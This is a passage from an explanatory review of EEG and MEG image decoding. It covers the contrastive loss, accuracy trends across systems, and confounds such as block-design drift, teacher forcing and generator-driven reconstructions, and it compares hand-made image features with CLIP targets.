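$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first fraction compares the true picture with every picture in the batch, for one EEG response. The second compares the true EEG response with every response in the batch, for one picture. Every fraction lies between 0 and 1, and the loss approaches 0 only as all of them approach 1.

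Take a batch of three pairs with these cosines, and let $\tau$ be 0.1:

| | Strawberry picture | Antelope picture | Chair picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG for strawberry | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| EEG for antelope | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| EEG for chair | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Dividing by 0.1 turns the first row into scores of 5, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, so the strawberry's fraction is 148.4 / 158.5, or 0.94, and its negative logarithm is 0.07. The same calculation for the antelope and chair rows gives fractions of 0.71 and 0.24, which contribute 0.35 and 1.41. The column fractions are 0.79, 0.84 and 0.58, which contribute 0.24, 0.17 and 0.55. The six contributions add up to about 2.78, and dividing by $2B = 6$ gives a loss of 0.46. If all nine cosines were equal, the loss would be $\log 3$, or 1.10.

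Top-1 accuracy comes from the same table. The strawberry and antelope responses score highest with their own pictures, but the chair response scores higher with the strawberry (0.3) than with the chair (0.2), so accuracy is two out of three, or 67%. If we instead match each picture to an EEG response, reading down the columns, all three choices are correct. The published figures are for matching EEG to pictures, and a system can do noticeably better in one direction than the other.

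The temperature affects training but not the ranking. With $\tau = 1$, the strawberry's fraction in the first row would be only 0.41, and training would keep adjusting the model for a pair it already gets right. ReTarget fixes $\tau$ at 0.07, which would make the fraction 0.98. NICE learns the temperature along with its other trained parameters.

This loss treats every other picture in the batch as equally wrong. The training set has ten pictures of each kind of object, so in a random batch of 1,024 training pairs, a strawberry picture has about a 44% chance of appearing with at least one other strawberry picture. When that happens, the loss penalizes similarity between the EEG for one strawberry picture and the image of the other, just as it would if the other picture showed an antelope. The loss rewards any information that distinguishes individual photographs, so knowing the kind of object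 helps only to the extent that it distinguishes them.

### Accuracy since 2023

The table gives average top-1 accuracy on the 200 test pictures for encoders trained and tested on the same person, and for encoders tested on a person not in the training data. The figures for NICE, UBP, NeuroBridge and ATM (Li and colleagues' system) are those that Du and colleagues list. The LVBP figures come from *Leveraging Visual Blur Perception Characteristics for EEG Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), and the DTHA figures come from *Complementarity-Driven Dual-Teacher Hierarchical Alignment for Zero-Shot EEG-to-Image Retrieval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026).

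| System | What the EEG encoder learns to match | Same person | New person |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE | CLIP's final embedding | 16.1% | 6.2% |
| ATM | CLIP's final embedding, with a new EEG encoder | 27.1% | 11.9% |
| UBP | Embeddings of blurred pictures | 50.9% | 12.4% |
| NeuroBridge | Embeddings of blurred, noisy and coarsened pictures | 63.2% | 19.0% |
| LVBP | CLIP embeddings at ten levels of blur | 80.0% | 20.0% |
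| Shallow Alignment (Du and colleagues) | A middle layer of a large image encoder | 82.6% | 21.8% |
| DTHA | CLIP at twelve levels of blur, plus early layers of DINOv2 | 92.4% | 25.6% |
| ReTarget | Hand-made features, plus a middle layer adjusted to the EEG | 94.8% | 30.0% |

DTHA and ReTarget both date from November 2026. When the model is trained and tested on the same person, top-5 accuracy rose from 43.6% with NICE to 99.7% with ReTarget, so ReTarget almost always ranks the viewed picture in its top five.

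After ATM, most of the new ideas concern the image side. When Du and colleagues moved the target from the final output of their best image encoder to a layer about 60% of the way through, accuracy rose from 55.9% to 82.6%. The target keeps changing, so although NICE's 16.1% is a result about CLIP's final embedding, ReTarget's 94.8% is not about CLIP at all. The section on appearance and meaning discusses why middle layers and hand-made features work so well.

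One branch of ReTarget matches the EEG to edge, texture and colour measurements, without a trained vision model. The other uses an image encoder trained on computer-generated pictures and then on human similarity judgements. Pictures generated from the same caption counted as matching during training, but unlike CLIP's image encoder, this one has no paired text encoder. ReTarget also fine-tunes the encoder to fit the EEG, so the result is weaker evidence about the original encoder. However, the fine-tuning accounts for little of the accuracy, since the two branches together reached 93.5% with the encoder frozen.

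The 16.1% that starts the series also does not match the main results of Song and colleagues, who reported 13.8% for the basic version of NICE and 15.6% for a version with an added attention module. Their test differed from most later ones. They averaged the embeddings of other pictures of each kind of test object into one template, then checked which template matched the EEG best. The templates excluded the viewed photograph, so details specific to it, such as the background colour, helped much less. This is the better test for a claim about shared concepts, but unfortunately papers on later systems mostly report retrieval of the exact photograph.

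Some of the later figures are the best of several attempts. Du and colleagues picked the layer with the highest accuracy among those they tried, which tends to inflate the result. The effect is probably small compared with a gain of 27 points, but it could matter when two systems differ by only two or three points. Liu and colleagues held out 5% of the training data to choose between versions of their model, as did Wu and colleagues. ReTarget's developers set two of its weights using 200 held-out kinds of object.

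### People the encoder has not seen

To test a system on new people, researchers train it on nine participants, test it on the tenth, and repeat this until each participant has been tested once. ReTarget's accuracy on this test is 30.0%, which is sixty times the chance rate, so some of what its encoder learns carries over to new people. But that is less than a third of the accuracy when training and testing use the same person.

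ReTarget identified 96.2% of the pictures for participant 3 after training on that participant, but only 21.6% after training on the other nine people. Noisy recordings don't explain the gap, because the first result shows that participant 3's recordings contain enough information to tell the pictures apart.

Liu and colleagues attribute the weak transfer to differences between individuals, and anatomy is a likely source of these. The voltage at an electrode depends on which way the active patch of cortex faces, and the folds of the cortex vary from person to person. Two people could respond to a picture of an antelope with the same pattern of activity in corresponding areas and still produce different voltages at every electrode. Electrode placement and the timing of the response also vary. An encoder trained on other people cannot correct for these differences.

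Weak transfer is therefore compatible with people sharing concepts with one another and with the model, but it limits what high same-person accuracy can show. If an encoder had found a concept such as "animal" in a form common to all brains, it should also work on people it wasn't trained on. Instead, it loses most of its accuracy on them. The lost accuracy depends on features of one person's EEG. Retrieval accuracy doesn't show whether these features are that person's version of a common concept or have nothing to do with concepts.

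ReTarget's results hint that deep features transfer between people better than hand-made ones. Accuracy fell from 76.4% for the same person to 14.8% for a new one in the branch with hand-made features, and from 89.1% to 28.3% in the branch with the deep encoder. The deep features thus kept about a third of their accuracy, and the hand-made ones about a fifth. Perhaps the responses that deep features capture are more similar across people. Anatomy could also explain the difference, since much of the early visual cortex lies inside a deep fold whose shape differs between people.

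A short calibration would help separate these explanations. Researchers could freeze an encoder trained on nine people, record a tenth person looking at a few hundred training pictures, and fit a single linear map from that person's channels to the others'. If accuracy on the test pictures came close to same-person accuracy, the difference would lie mostly in how brain activity reaches the electrodes. If it stayed low, the responses would have to differ in some more complicated way, or the map would need more data. Researchers could also compare which pictures evoke similar responses in each person, which doesn't require the same picture to produce the same voltages in everyone.

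### Results with magnetic recordings

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields produced by the brain's electrical activity. To make the THINGS-MEG dataset, Hebart, Contier and colleagues recorded four people over 12 sessions each (*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, 2023). The participants saw 12 different pictures of each of 1,854 kinds of object, each picture once, and 200 test pictures 12 times each. Removing the kinds of object in the test pictures leaves 19,848 training pictures. The pace was much slower than in the EEG experiment. Each picture stayed on screen for 500 milliseconds, with a gap of 800 to 1,200 milliseconds before the next, according to *Dynamic representation of multidimensional object properties in the human brain*.

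Accuracy is lower with MEG than with EEG. With training and testing on the same person, UBP reached 26.7%, NeuroBridge 32.2%, LVBP 44.0%, ReTarget 44.1%, Shallow Alignment 48.0% and DTHA 64.4%. On a new person, accuracy ranged from 2.2% to 5.6%, a weak result that is expected with only three people to train on. The MEG test recordings also average 12 showings instead of 80, so the lower accuracy doesn't mean that MEG has less in common with the models.

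The individual results are more informative than the averages. DTHA identified 39.8%, 90.2%, 75.0% and 52.5% of the pictures for the four participants. Hebart and colleagues had estimated how much of each participant's response is consistent across repeated showings of the same picture, and the second and third participants had the highest estimates. If the papers number the participants in the same order, the two people with the most consistent recordings also gave the best accuracy. The pictures and image encoders were the same for all four, so the 50-point spread can't be due to the vision models.

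The ranking of systems also changes between EEG and MEG. ReTarget beats DTHA by about two points on EEG but trails it by 20 on MEG. Its developers kept their EEG settings for MEG, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a claim that one set of image features is closer to the brain than another should hold on more than one kind of recording.

### Gallery size

Chance is 0.5%, and a high score requires very reliable comparisons. If the true picture ranks above each of the 199 other candidates independently with probability $p$, top-1 accuracy is $p^{199}$. An accuracy of 16.1% then requires $p$ to be about 99.1%, and the 76.4% achieved with the hand-made features requires about 99.9%. Under this assumption, even NICE would almost always pick the true picture from two candidates.

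However, assuming independence exaggerates how hard it is to pick the true picture out of 200. Random guessing gets half of all two-way comparisons right, so independence would imply a 200-way success rate of $0.5^{199}$, which is practically zero, but the actual rate is 1 in 200. The comparisons are dependent because they all use the same score for the true picture, so when that score is low, many of them fail together.

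A more realistic model gives the true picture and each rival normally distributed scores with the same spread, and a higher average for the true picture. Choosing that average to fit the accuracy with 200 candidates gives approximate values for other galleries:

| Candidates | Chance | System with 16.1% at 200 | System with 76.4% at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 88% | 99.4% |
| 10 | 10% | 57% | 96% |
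| 200 | 0.5% | 16.1% | 76.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 7% | 60% |

Under these assumptions, the same system's accuracy could correctly be reported as 88%, 57% or 7%, depending on the gallery size. An accuracy figure is close to meaningless without that size, and the choice of other pictures in the gallery matters as much as their number. The 200 test pictures all show different kinds of object, so a gallery of 200 antelope photographs would be much harder.

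Accuracy on the standard gallery of 200 pictures is also close to its ceiling. By Fano's inequality, a decoder with 16.1% accuracy must have at least 0.6 bits of information about which picture the person saw, and one with 94.8% accuracy must have at least 6.9 bits, out of a possible 7.6. Systems at the higher accuracy have little room left to improve, so the test can no longer separate good image features from slightly better ones. Each picture accounts for half a percentage point of a person's score, and all ten people saw the same 200, so adding participants doesn't widen the range of pictures.

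### Averaging over repeated showings

Accuracy depends heavily on averaging the EEG over the 80 showings of each test picture. NICE scored 9.9% when Song and colleagues averaged ten showings, and levelled off above 13% once they averaged 25 or more. More accurate systems may depend on averaging even more. ReTarget's deep branch identified 89.1% of the test pictures, but about 43% of pictures that people saw only four times each, from 200 kinds held out of the training set.

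Both tests used 200 candidates and kinds of object that the encoder hadn't seen. The held-out test left fewer kinds for training (1,454 instead of 1,654), but *What Should EEG Be Aligned To?* attributes its lower accuracy to the smaller number of showings. Showing a person each picture only four times doesn't make the vision model any less like the brain, so a comparison between two models has to use the same number of showings for both. Anyone comparing two published figures should check that number first.

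For a device that has to work from a single glance, 43% is the more relevant figure, and even that is optimistic. For a question about representations, averaging is legitimate because noise in the recording carries no information about the brain or the model. But averaging keeps whatever happens at the same moment on every showing and weakens anything whose timing varies. *What Should EEG Be Aligned To?* argues that early responses to physical properties, such as the direction of edges, are more consistent. If so, averaging 80 showings reduces noise but also gives more weight to the picture's appearance, which may be one reason why simple image features can identify three pictures in four.

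## Checking that the information came from the brain

A decoder can score well without using the brain's response to the picture. It may use another signal in the recording that correlates with the right answer, receive part of the answer during the test, or pass a vague guess to a generator that turns almost any input into a convincing picture. Researchers have documented all of these faults, and a check that exposes one can miss the others.

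### Slow drift in recordings made in blocks

In 2017 Spampinato and colleagues reported that they could tell from EEG which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Six people saw 50 photographs of each kind, for half a second each. The photographs of each kind appeared one after another in a single 25-second block, with a blank screen for 10 seconds between blocks.

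EEG drifts over time whatever the person is looking at, partly because the electrical potential of the skin changes slowly. Recordings made close together in time are therefore more alike than recordings made far apart. Spampinato and colleagues trained on 80% of the photographs, so each test photograph had about 40 training photographs from the same 25 seconds. A classifier could identify the right kind of object using only signs of when the recording was made, without any information about the photograph. Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues, in *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (2021), compare the EEG signal to a clock.

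Li, Johansen and colleagues (not the Li and colleagues who built ATM) showed that this was happening in *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments* (2020). They first reran the published code on the published recordings. According to their preprint, *Training on the test set?* (2018), accuracy was 93.7% with the full recording for each photograph and 92.9% with a single millisecond taken at a random moment. The brain's response to a picture changes over hundreds of milliseconds, so a classifier that does almost as well with one random millisecond is probably using something that stays constant throughout the block.

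They then recorded six new people looking at the same photographs, both in blocks and in random order. With random order, accuracy fell to chance. Next they relabeled the random-order recordings by when each photograph was shown, so the first 50 counted as class 1, the next 50 as class 2, and so on. These labels had nothing to do with what the pictures showed, yet classifiers identified them almost perfectly from unfiltered recordings. This is the most convincing test, because only the time of recording was left to decode.

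Li and colleagues also filtered slow changes out of the original recordings, and the original classifier's accuracy fell from about 93% to about 32%.

In 2017, Spampinato and colleagues also trained image-recognition networks to predict the 128 numbers their EEG network computed for each photograph, and described the result as computer vision driven by brain signals. Li and colleagues replaced those 128 numbers with random codes, starting from one code for each kind of object, and the networks did as well or better. The EEG network had learned to output little more than the class label, and a random code can stand for a label just as well. The substitution worked because the same kinds of object appeared in training and testing, unlike in THINGS-EEG2.

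### The reply and the later exchanges

In *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020), Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues conceded that drift had inflated the original figure. They had used unfiltered recordings, although the 2017 paper described filtering. But they argued that drift explained only a small part of the accuracy, because their newer network, EEGChannelNet, still reached 48.8% when they kept only activity between 55 and 95 cycles a second.

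Palazzo and colleagues also tested their classifiers on the blank screens between blocks. If the classifiers were relying on when the EEG was recorded, they should have assigned each blank to the class just before or just after it. This happened for 3.8% to 9.1% of the blanks, and chance was 5%. Palazzo and colleagues attributed the critics' results to training a separate classifier for each person and to recording sessions of more than 23 minutes without breaks, which would have made people inattentive.

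Their own random-order recordings are the weakest part of this defence. Sessions lasted about 11.5 minutes, and every classifier scored between 2.1% and 3.0% with the true labels. They suggest that random order suppresses the brain's response to the pictures. But THINGS-EEG2 uses random order at a much faster pace and still gives high accuracy after averaging, so random order alone can't remove the response. The blank-screen test is also hard to interpret, because a classifier trained on responses to pictures may fail on blank screens for other reasons.

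In *Confounds in the Data*, Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues then tested EEGChannelNet on the disputed recordings and on the critics' own. The table compares it with a support vector machine, a much simpler classifier. The critics' recordings are unfiltered and come from one participant. Chance accuracy is 2.5% throughout.

| Recordings and test | Support vector machine | EEGChannelNet |
|---|---|---|
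| 2017 recordings, tested within the same blocks | 94.4% | 65.0% |
| 2017 recordings, tested on a new person | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| New recordings in blocks, tested within the same blocks | 99.9% | 96.5% |
| New recordings in blocks, tested on a second run in the same order | 27.7% | 10.0% |
| New recordings in blocks, tested on a run in a different order | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| New recordings in random order, true labels | 2.9% | 2.1% |
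| New recordings in random order, one arbitrary label per block | 100.0% | 96.0% |

The low accuracy on a new person is inconclusive by itself, since EEG encoders usually lose most of their accuracy on people they weren't trained on. Comparing two runs from the same person is more informative. Accuracy was above chance when both runs showed the classes in the same order and close to chance when the order differed. Separate runs for training and test data are therefore not enough if the class order stays the same.

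Filtering doesn't solve the problem either. It removes slow changes in voltage, but the strength of fast activity also changes slowly, and a filter that keeps fast activity keeps those changes too. When Ahmed and colleagues tested networks on filtered recordings with stimuli in random order, one network identified the arbitrary block labels 19% to 84% of the time, depending on the person.

Ahmed and colleagues showed one man 40,000 photographs in random order to find out how much a classifier can learn without the confound. The photographs covered 40 kinds of object, with 1,000 of each, and the recordings took ten sessions of about six hours. The best of eight classifiers reached 7.0% accuracy, while EEGChannelNet stayed at 2.5%, which is chance level. They concluded that the methods then in use could not usefully classify objects from single EEG trials. Current retrieval scores don't contradict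 this, because retrieval systems work from averaged recordings and can use any detail of the photograph.

The argument continued over whether averaging trials would make EEGChannelNet work. Bharadwaj, Wilbur and Siskind (2023), in *Still an Ineffective Method With supertrials/ERPs*, tested EEGChannelNet on averaged trials from a large dataset without the confound. It did not perform above chance, though some other methods did. Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2024), in *Rebuttal to 'Comments on 'Decoding Brain Representations by Multimodal Learning''*, called that evaluation ineffective and unfair.

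The two groups still disagree about EEGChannelNet, but they agree that drift inflated the 2017 result, and neither has come near 83% accuracy with pictures shown in random order. Each person in the 2017 dataset saw each class in only one block, so no split of one person's recordings can separate the effect of class from the effect of time. An alignment study's accuracy on this dataset therefore deserves very little weight.

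### Text decoded from noise

A system can also receive the answer during the test. EEG-to-text systems try to write out the sentence a person is reading. Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, examined a design that turns the EEG for each word into 840 numbers. An encoder processes these numbers and feeds the result to a pretrained language model, which writes the sentence piece by piece. The recordings came from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles.

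Developers often train such systems by teacher forcing. Before predicting each word, the system receives the correct preceding words, even if its own predictions were wrong. This is normal in training, but several groups had also done it in testing, where it reveals much of the answer. For example, a reader who sees "a standard-issue crime" can guess that the next word is "drama" without a brain recording.

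Jo and colleagues trained and tested the system on EEG and on random numbers, in every combination. The table gives BLEU-1 scores for BART, a language model. BLEU-1 is roughly the percentage of words in the output that also occur in the correct sentence.

| Trained on | Tested on | With the correct preceding words | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.31 | 13.69 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.34 | 13.87 |
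| Noise | EEG | 39.67 | 14.05 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.69 | 14.22 |

Noise scored as well as EEG in every condition. Without teacher forcing, the EEG score fell by about two-thirds, to 13.69. That drop alone would not have revealed that EEG did no better than noise, because 13.69 could pass for a modest success without the noise score of 14.22 for comparison. The generated text was also very poor. For a review that called a film neither good nor terrible, the system trained and tested on EEG wrote "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946."

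T5, one of the other language models, scored slightly higher with EEG than with noise when it wrote unaided (16.64 against 15.54). On a different mix of reading tasks, the gap shrank to half a point. Differences this small could come from chance variation between training runs, so they are weak evidence that the system had learned anything from the brain.

Later work has acknowledged the problem more than it has solved it. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) reports that several leading systems are still tested with teacher forcing because the text they produce without it is too poor to assess. The developers of DeWave, one of these systems, acknowledge using it to stop errors from accumulating. Their test therefore measures how well the system predicts each word given the correct previous one.

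Image retrieval is much less prone to this fault because it has no language model that can write plausible text without information from the EEG. If an EEG encoder produced the same vector for every input, the system would retrieve the same picture for all 200 test responses and be right once, which is the chance rate of 0.5%. A system that passes EEG to a multimodal assistant and asks for a caption has the same weakness as EEG-to-text and needs the same comparison with noise.

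### Convincing pictures from shuffled recordings

Some systems generate the picture a person saw instead of choosing it from a gallery. They usually predict an embedding from the brain recording and give it to a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by the embedding. The diffusion model was trained on a huge number of real pictures, so its output tends to look real even when the embedding is poor. If the recording supports only a rough guess such as "animal outdoors", the model will still add fur, grass and sunlight, and these details may not match the picture the person saw.

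Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, tested two methods of this kind, StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser. Both use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. The methods worked well on the Natural Scenes Dataset, which they were designed for. They did much worse on another dataset, whose test pictures showed different kinds of things from its training pictures. They produced realistic images even when the person had seen a simple geometric shape.

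Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled the values of each voxel among the test pictures, which should destroy any information about which picture a person saw. The StableDiffusionReconstruction study had generated five images for each test picture and shown the one most similar to the original. When Shirakawa and colleagues selected images the same way, the shuffled recordings also produced convincing examples.

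Selection can do this because the pictures in the dataset are not very varied. Each person provided about 30,000 brain samples, but the pictures they saw fell into only about 40 groups, such as airplanes, giraffes and tennis. If these groups were equally common and the generator picked one at random, a single image would show the right kind of thing one time in 40, and at least one of five images would do so about 12% of the time. With several hundred test pictures, there would be plenty of good examples to print.

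They also gave the generators the true embeddings of the test pictures, as if the brain decoding had been perfect. The generated pictures resembled the originals in meaning but not in appearance. A mismatch in detail therefore can't show whether the brain recording contained that detail, and neither can a match.

### Output dimension collapse

A decoder trained on pictures with little variety may be unable to predict anything outside that variety, however good the recording is. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. For linear regression it follows from the form of the predictions. If $y_1,\dots,y_N$ are the embeddings of the training pictures, the predicted embedding for a new brain response is

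$$\hat y=\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,y_i$$

The weights $m_i$ depend on the new response and the training responses, but the prediction is always a weighted sum of training embeddings.

In a simplified example, embeddings have three numbers and the training pictures show only strawberries, (1, 1, 0), and antelopes, (0, 0, 1). The decoder outputs a weighted sum of these, which always has the form $(a, a, b)$. If someone looks at a chair, whose embedding is (1, 0, 0), the closest the decoder can get is (0.5, 0.5, 0). This has a cosine of 1 with the strawberry and only 0.71 with the chair, so a generator would draw a strawberry. If the recording were pure noise, the prediction would still be some mixture of strawberry and antelope, and the generator could draw a realistic picture from it.

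The same prediction would pass an easy identification test. Given the chair and the antelope, the decoder would correctly choose the chair, because its prediction has a cosine of 0.71 with the chair and 0 with the antelope. Shirakawa and colleagues found this pattern in real recordings when they removed one group of pictures from the training data and tested the decoder on that group. In many of these tests, none of the predictions landed in the right group, yet the decoder's accuracy at choosing the true picture over a random alternative was often above 50%.

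Such two-way tests are easy to score well on in any case. Suppose the test pictures fall into $k$ equally common categories, and a decoder always tells categories apart but chooses at random within them. Its two-way accuracy is $1-\frac{1}{2k}$, which is 75% for two categories and 98.75% for 40. A score near 99% could therefore come from a decoder that identifies only a picture's category.

More varied training pictures reduce the problem. In simulations by Shirakawa and colleagues, the number of training groups a decoder needed before it could handle new groups grew roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions in the embedding. THINGS-EEG2 has a far greater variety of objects than a dataset with 40 groups, so it is much less prone to the problem. Nonlinear encoders can collapse too, though, so researchers should check how many independent directions their predicted embeddings vary in.

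### How much of the recording a generator needs

In *BrainBits*, Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how much of an fMRI recording these methods need. They used a linear layer, called a bottleneck, to compress the recording into a small set of numbers, and retrained each method to work from those numbers alone.

Compressing Brain-Diffuser's input from about 14,000 voxels to 50 numbers produced pictures that kept 95% of the original score for CLIP similarity, 89% for correlation between pixels, 75% for DreamSim (a learned measure of perceptual similarity) and 100% for SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure. Even 50 numbers were more than the method used, since about 16 independent directions accounted for 95% of their variation, compared with 2,257 for the full recordings.

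The result means that a sharper picture is poor evidence of better brain decoding, because a better generator can produce one from the same fifty numbers. Brain-Diffuser may still use the brain data, since fifty numbers can hold far more information than it takes to pick one picture from 200. The bottleneck also put most of its weight on early visual cortex, and larger bottlenecks did not add new areas. A good reconstruction may therefore depend mainly on areas that process simple visual features, which makes it weak support for the claim that the brain and the model share concepts.

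Mayo and colleagues recommend reporting the scores each method gets from random input and from the true embeddings. In their tests, random input scored high and the true embeddings scored surprisingly low, which left little room for the brain recording to make a difference. Suppose random input scores 0.5, the brain recording 0.6 and the true embeddings 0.7. The recording then achieves half of the possible improvement over random input, which the 0.6 alone doesn't show.

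The studies by Shirakawa and colleagues and by Mayo and colleagues both used fMRI and generators that have since improved, so their figures don't measure current EEG systems. The risk is probably greater with EEG because it carries less spatial detail than fMRI, so the generator has to supply more of the picture.

### Scoring reconstructed pictures

Tiwari, Subrahmanyam and colleagues (2026) studied EEG directly in *Lost in Visual Translation*. They collected 6,855 pairs of original and reconstructed pictures from four systems, including ATM, and asked whether the usual scores reflect similarity in meaning. A captioning model described both pictures in each pair, and a language model measured how similar the two captions were.

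SSIM had a correlation of −0.04 with caption similarity, and the average squared difference between pixels did no better. DreamSim and a CLIP-based score had correlations of 0.48 and 0.50. Among the quarter of pairs with the most similar captions, 27.7% ranked in the worst quarter by SSIM, about as many as would by a random score, compared with only 6.0% by the CLIP-based score. If a study reports SSIM alone, readers can therefore tell almost nothing about whether its reconstructions show the right kind of thing.

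A CLIP-based score has a different weakness when the EEG encoder was trained to match CLIP. CLIP then provides both the training target and the score, so any feature that CLIP does not capture will be missing from both.

Tiwari and colleagues propose asking four vision-language models twelve questions about each pair of original and reconstructed images, six about appearance and six about meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average scores were low, ranging from 0.21 to 0.43 for appearance and from 0.16 to 0.35 for meaning. All four models gave the same answer only 44.7% of the time, so a single model would be an unreliable judge. Better scoring measures how good a reconstruction is, but not whether its quality came from the brain. To test that, researchers would have to score pictures generated from noise in the same way.

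Checking that the information came from the brain is harder when people imagine a picture instead of looking at one, because nobody else can see what they imagined. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026) reviewed attempts to reconstruct mental imagery and found that every reconstruction scored against an image came from fMRI. In the largest public EEG dataset on imagery, the target picture appears in every trial, so it is hard to separate imagining the picture from remembering what was just on the screen.

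Zhang and colleagues propose a measure of "neural dependence" that combines comparisons with uninformative brain signals, including a more demanding comparison within a single category. If swapping the recordings for two different antelopes leaves the score unchanged, the recording contributed at most the category, and the rest came from the generator. They present the measure as a diagnostic that nobody has yet validated. They also list ten items that studies should report, and none of the ten studies they checked reported all of them in a form readers could fully verify.

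### Controls to run

A decoder of the 2017 block recordings would pass a noise test, because random numbers contain no drift. An EEG-to-text system can fail the noise test even with sentences in random order. A study therefore needs several controls:

- Shuffle the pairings between recordings and pictures in the training data, retrain, and test on correct pairs. Retrieval should fall to chance. In a block design, shuffling single trials also breaks the link with time and so hides the drift, so researchers should give whole blocks arbitrary labels instead.
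- Replace the recordings with random numbers of the same size, in both training and testing. Everything else has to stay the same, including any correct words that the system receives and any selection of the best outputs.
- Present the pictures in random order, with a different order in each run. Researchers have to do this when they make the recordings, because no later analysis can fully separate the picture from the time. All showings of a test picture should stay out of the training data.
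- Run the generator without brain data, for instance from the average training embedding, and score its pictures in the same way. Running it from the true embeddings as well gives the highest score that perfect brain decoding could achieve.

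## Checking whether the match rests on appearance or meaning

A system that passes these controls uses the brain's response to the picture. But the brain responds to a picture's edges and colours as well as to the thing it shows, and either could be enough to find one photograph among 200. To test how well appearance alone works, researchers have replaced the vision model with simple measurements of the picture and matched EEG to those. This works so well that high retrieval accuracy alone is weak evidence of shared concepts.

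### Measuring a picture without recognising it

*What Should EEG Be Aligned To?* uses Gabor filters, histograms of oriented gradients (HOG) and colour histograms, three measurements older than deep learning.

A Gabor filter is a small patch of stripes that fades towards its edges. At position $(x,y)$ from its centre, its value is

$$G(x,y)=e^{-\frac{x^2+y^2}{2\sigma^2}}\cos\big(2\pi f(x\cos\theta+y\sin\theta)\big)$$

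where $\sigma$ sets the size of the patch, $f$ the number of stripes per pixel and $\theta$ their orientation. A program lays the filter over part of the picture, multiplies each pixel's brightness by the filter's value there, and adds up the products. Take a row of four pixels and a filter with the values +1, −1, +1, −1, ignoring the fading. Stripes with brightness 9, 1, 9, 1 give 16, while an even grey of 5, 5, 5, 5 gives 0. Stripes shifted by one pixel give −16, so the program keeps only the size of the response. Some cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to light in roughly this pattern, which is a reason to expect Gabor filters to match brain activity.

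ReTarget used 24 filters, one for each combination of four stripe widths and six orientations. It divided each picture into a grid of 16 regions and recorded the mean and spread of each filter's response in each region, which gives 768 numbers per picture.

HOG describes edges. At each pixel, it finds the direction in which brightness changes fastest and the rate of that change. It then divides the picture into cells of 32 × 32 pixels and adds up the changes within each cell for each of nine ranges of direction. Finally, it rescales neighbouring cells together to reduce the effect of contrast changes. A colour histogram records how much of a region has each level of red, green and blue, using 16 levels for each colour.

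For a photograph of a strawberry, the Gabor filters respond to the fine pattern of seeds, HOG records the outline, and the colour histogram records a lot of red in the middle of the picture. None of these measurements identifies the object as a fruit, but they can still be clues to what it is. HOG's inventors developed it to detect people in photographs, which works only because people have a typical outline.

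### Hand-made features against CLIP

ReTarget compresses the three descriptions to 256 numbers each, joins them and trains an EEG encoder to match the result. It trains separate encoders for other targets, using the same recordings and contrastive loss.

| What the EEG encoder learned to match | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greyscale pixels | 6.5% |
| Contrast between each spot and its surroundings | 46.7% |
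| CLIP's final layer | 47.3% |
| Gabor filters | 52.4% |
| CLIP's best layer | 70.8% |
| Gabor filters, HOG and colour together | 76.4% |

An EEG encoder can therefore identify about three in four pictures without a trained vision model. An accuracy of 60% or 70% with CLIP is no evidence that the brain and CLIP share concepts, since these three hand-made features together do better. A study that claims shared concepts should at least train the same EEG encoder on hand-made features and report the difference in accuracy.

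Raw brightness was nearly useless, so the success of the hand-made features depends on local contrast and orientation. Colour was the weakest of the three descriptions alone, but adding it to Gabor filters helped far more than adding HOG did. This makes sense because Gabor filters and HOG both measure edge orientation.

The comparison also depends on the EEG encoder. ReTarget repeated it with five EEG encoder designs, using its best deep target, a middle layer of an image encoder adjusted to human similarity judgments. With four of the designs, this target beat the hand-made features by about 7 to 13 points. With the fifth, a transformer, the two were nearly equal, at 66.0% and 66.5%.

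The system's mistakes also depended on the training target. For each wrong choice, the developers ranked the other 199 pictures by how closely they resembled the viewed one in Gabor features, HOG or colour. They then compared the chosen picture's rank with a baseline that paired wrong choices and viewed pictures at random. When they trained on Gabor features, wrong choices ranked about 30 percentile points above this baseline in Gabor similarity but only 4 in colour. When they trained on colour, wrong choices ranked 28 points above it in colour and 4 in Gabor similarity. Since the brain recordings were identical in both cases, a pattern of mistakes reflects what the encoder was trained to match as well as what the recordings captured.

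Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Closer, Align Better*, tested whether EEG contains information about appearance that CLIP's features miss. They compared only pictures of the same kind of object, such as two strawberries, so that the kind of object could not explain any differences in EEG. The more two pictures differed in simple visual attributes, the more their EEG tended to differ, especially early in the response. This held after they statistically controlled for the pictures' similarity in CLIP. They could also predict the attributes from EEG between 80 and 180 milliseconds well enough to tell two pictures of the same kind of object apart more often than chance.

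They then built AttrEcho, a system that adds HOG, texture and contour measurements to CLIP's features for nine regions of each picture. Accuracy rose from 76.0% with CLIP's features alone to 94.8%. When they shuffled the measurements among the regions of a picture, so that an edge on the left might count as one on the right, accuracy was only 80.5%. Most of the gain therefore came from information about the layout of a particular photograph, since moving an object within the frame doesn't change what it is.

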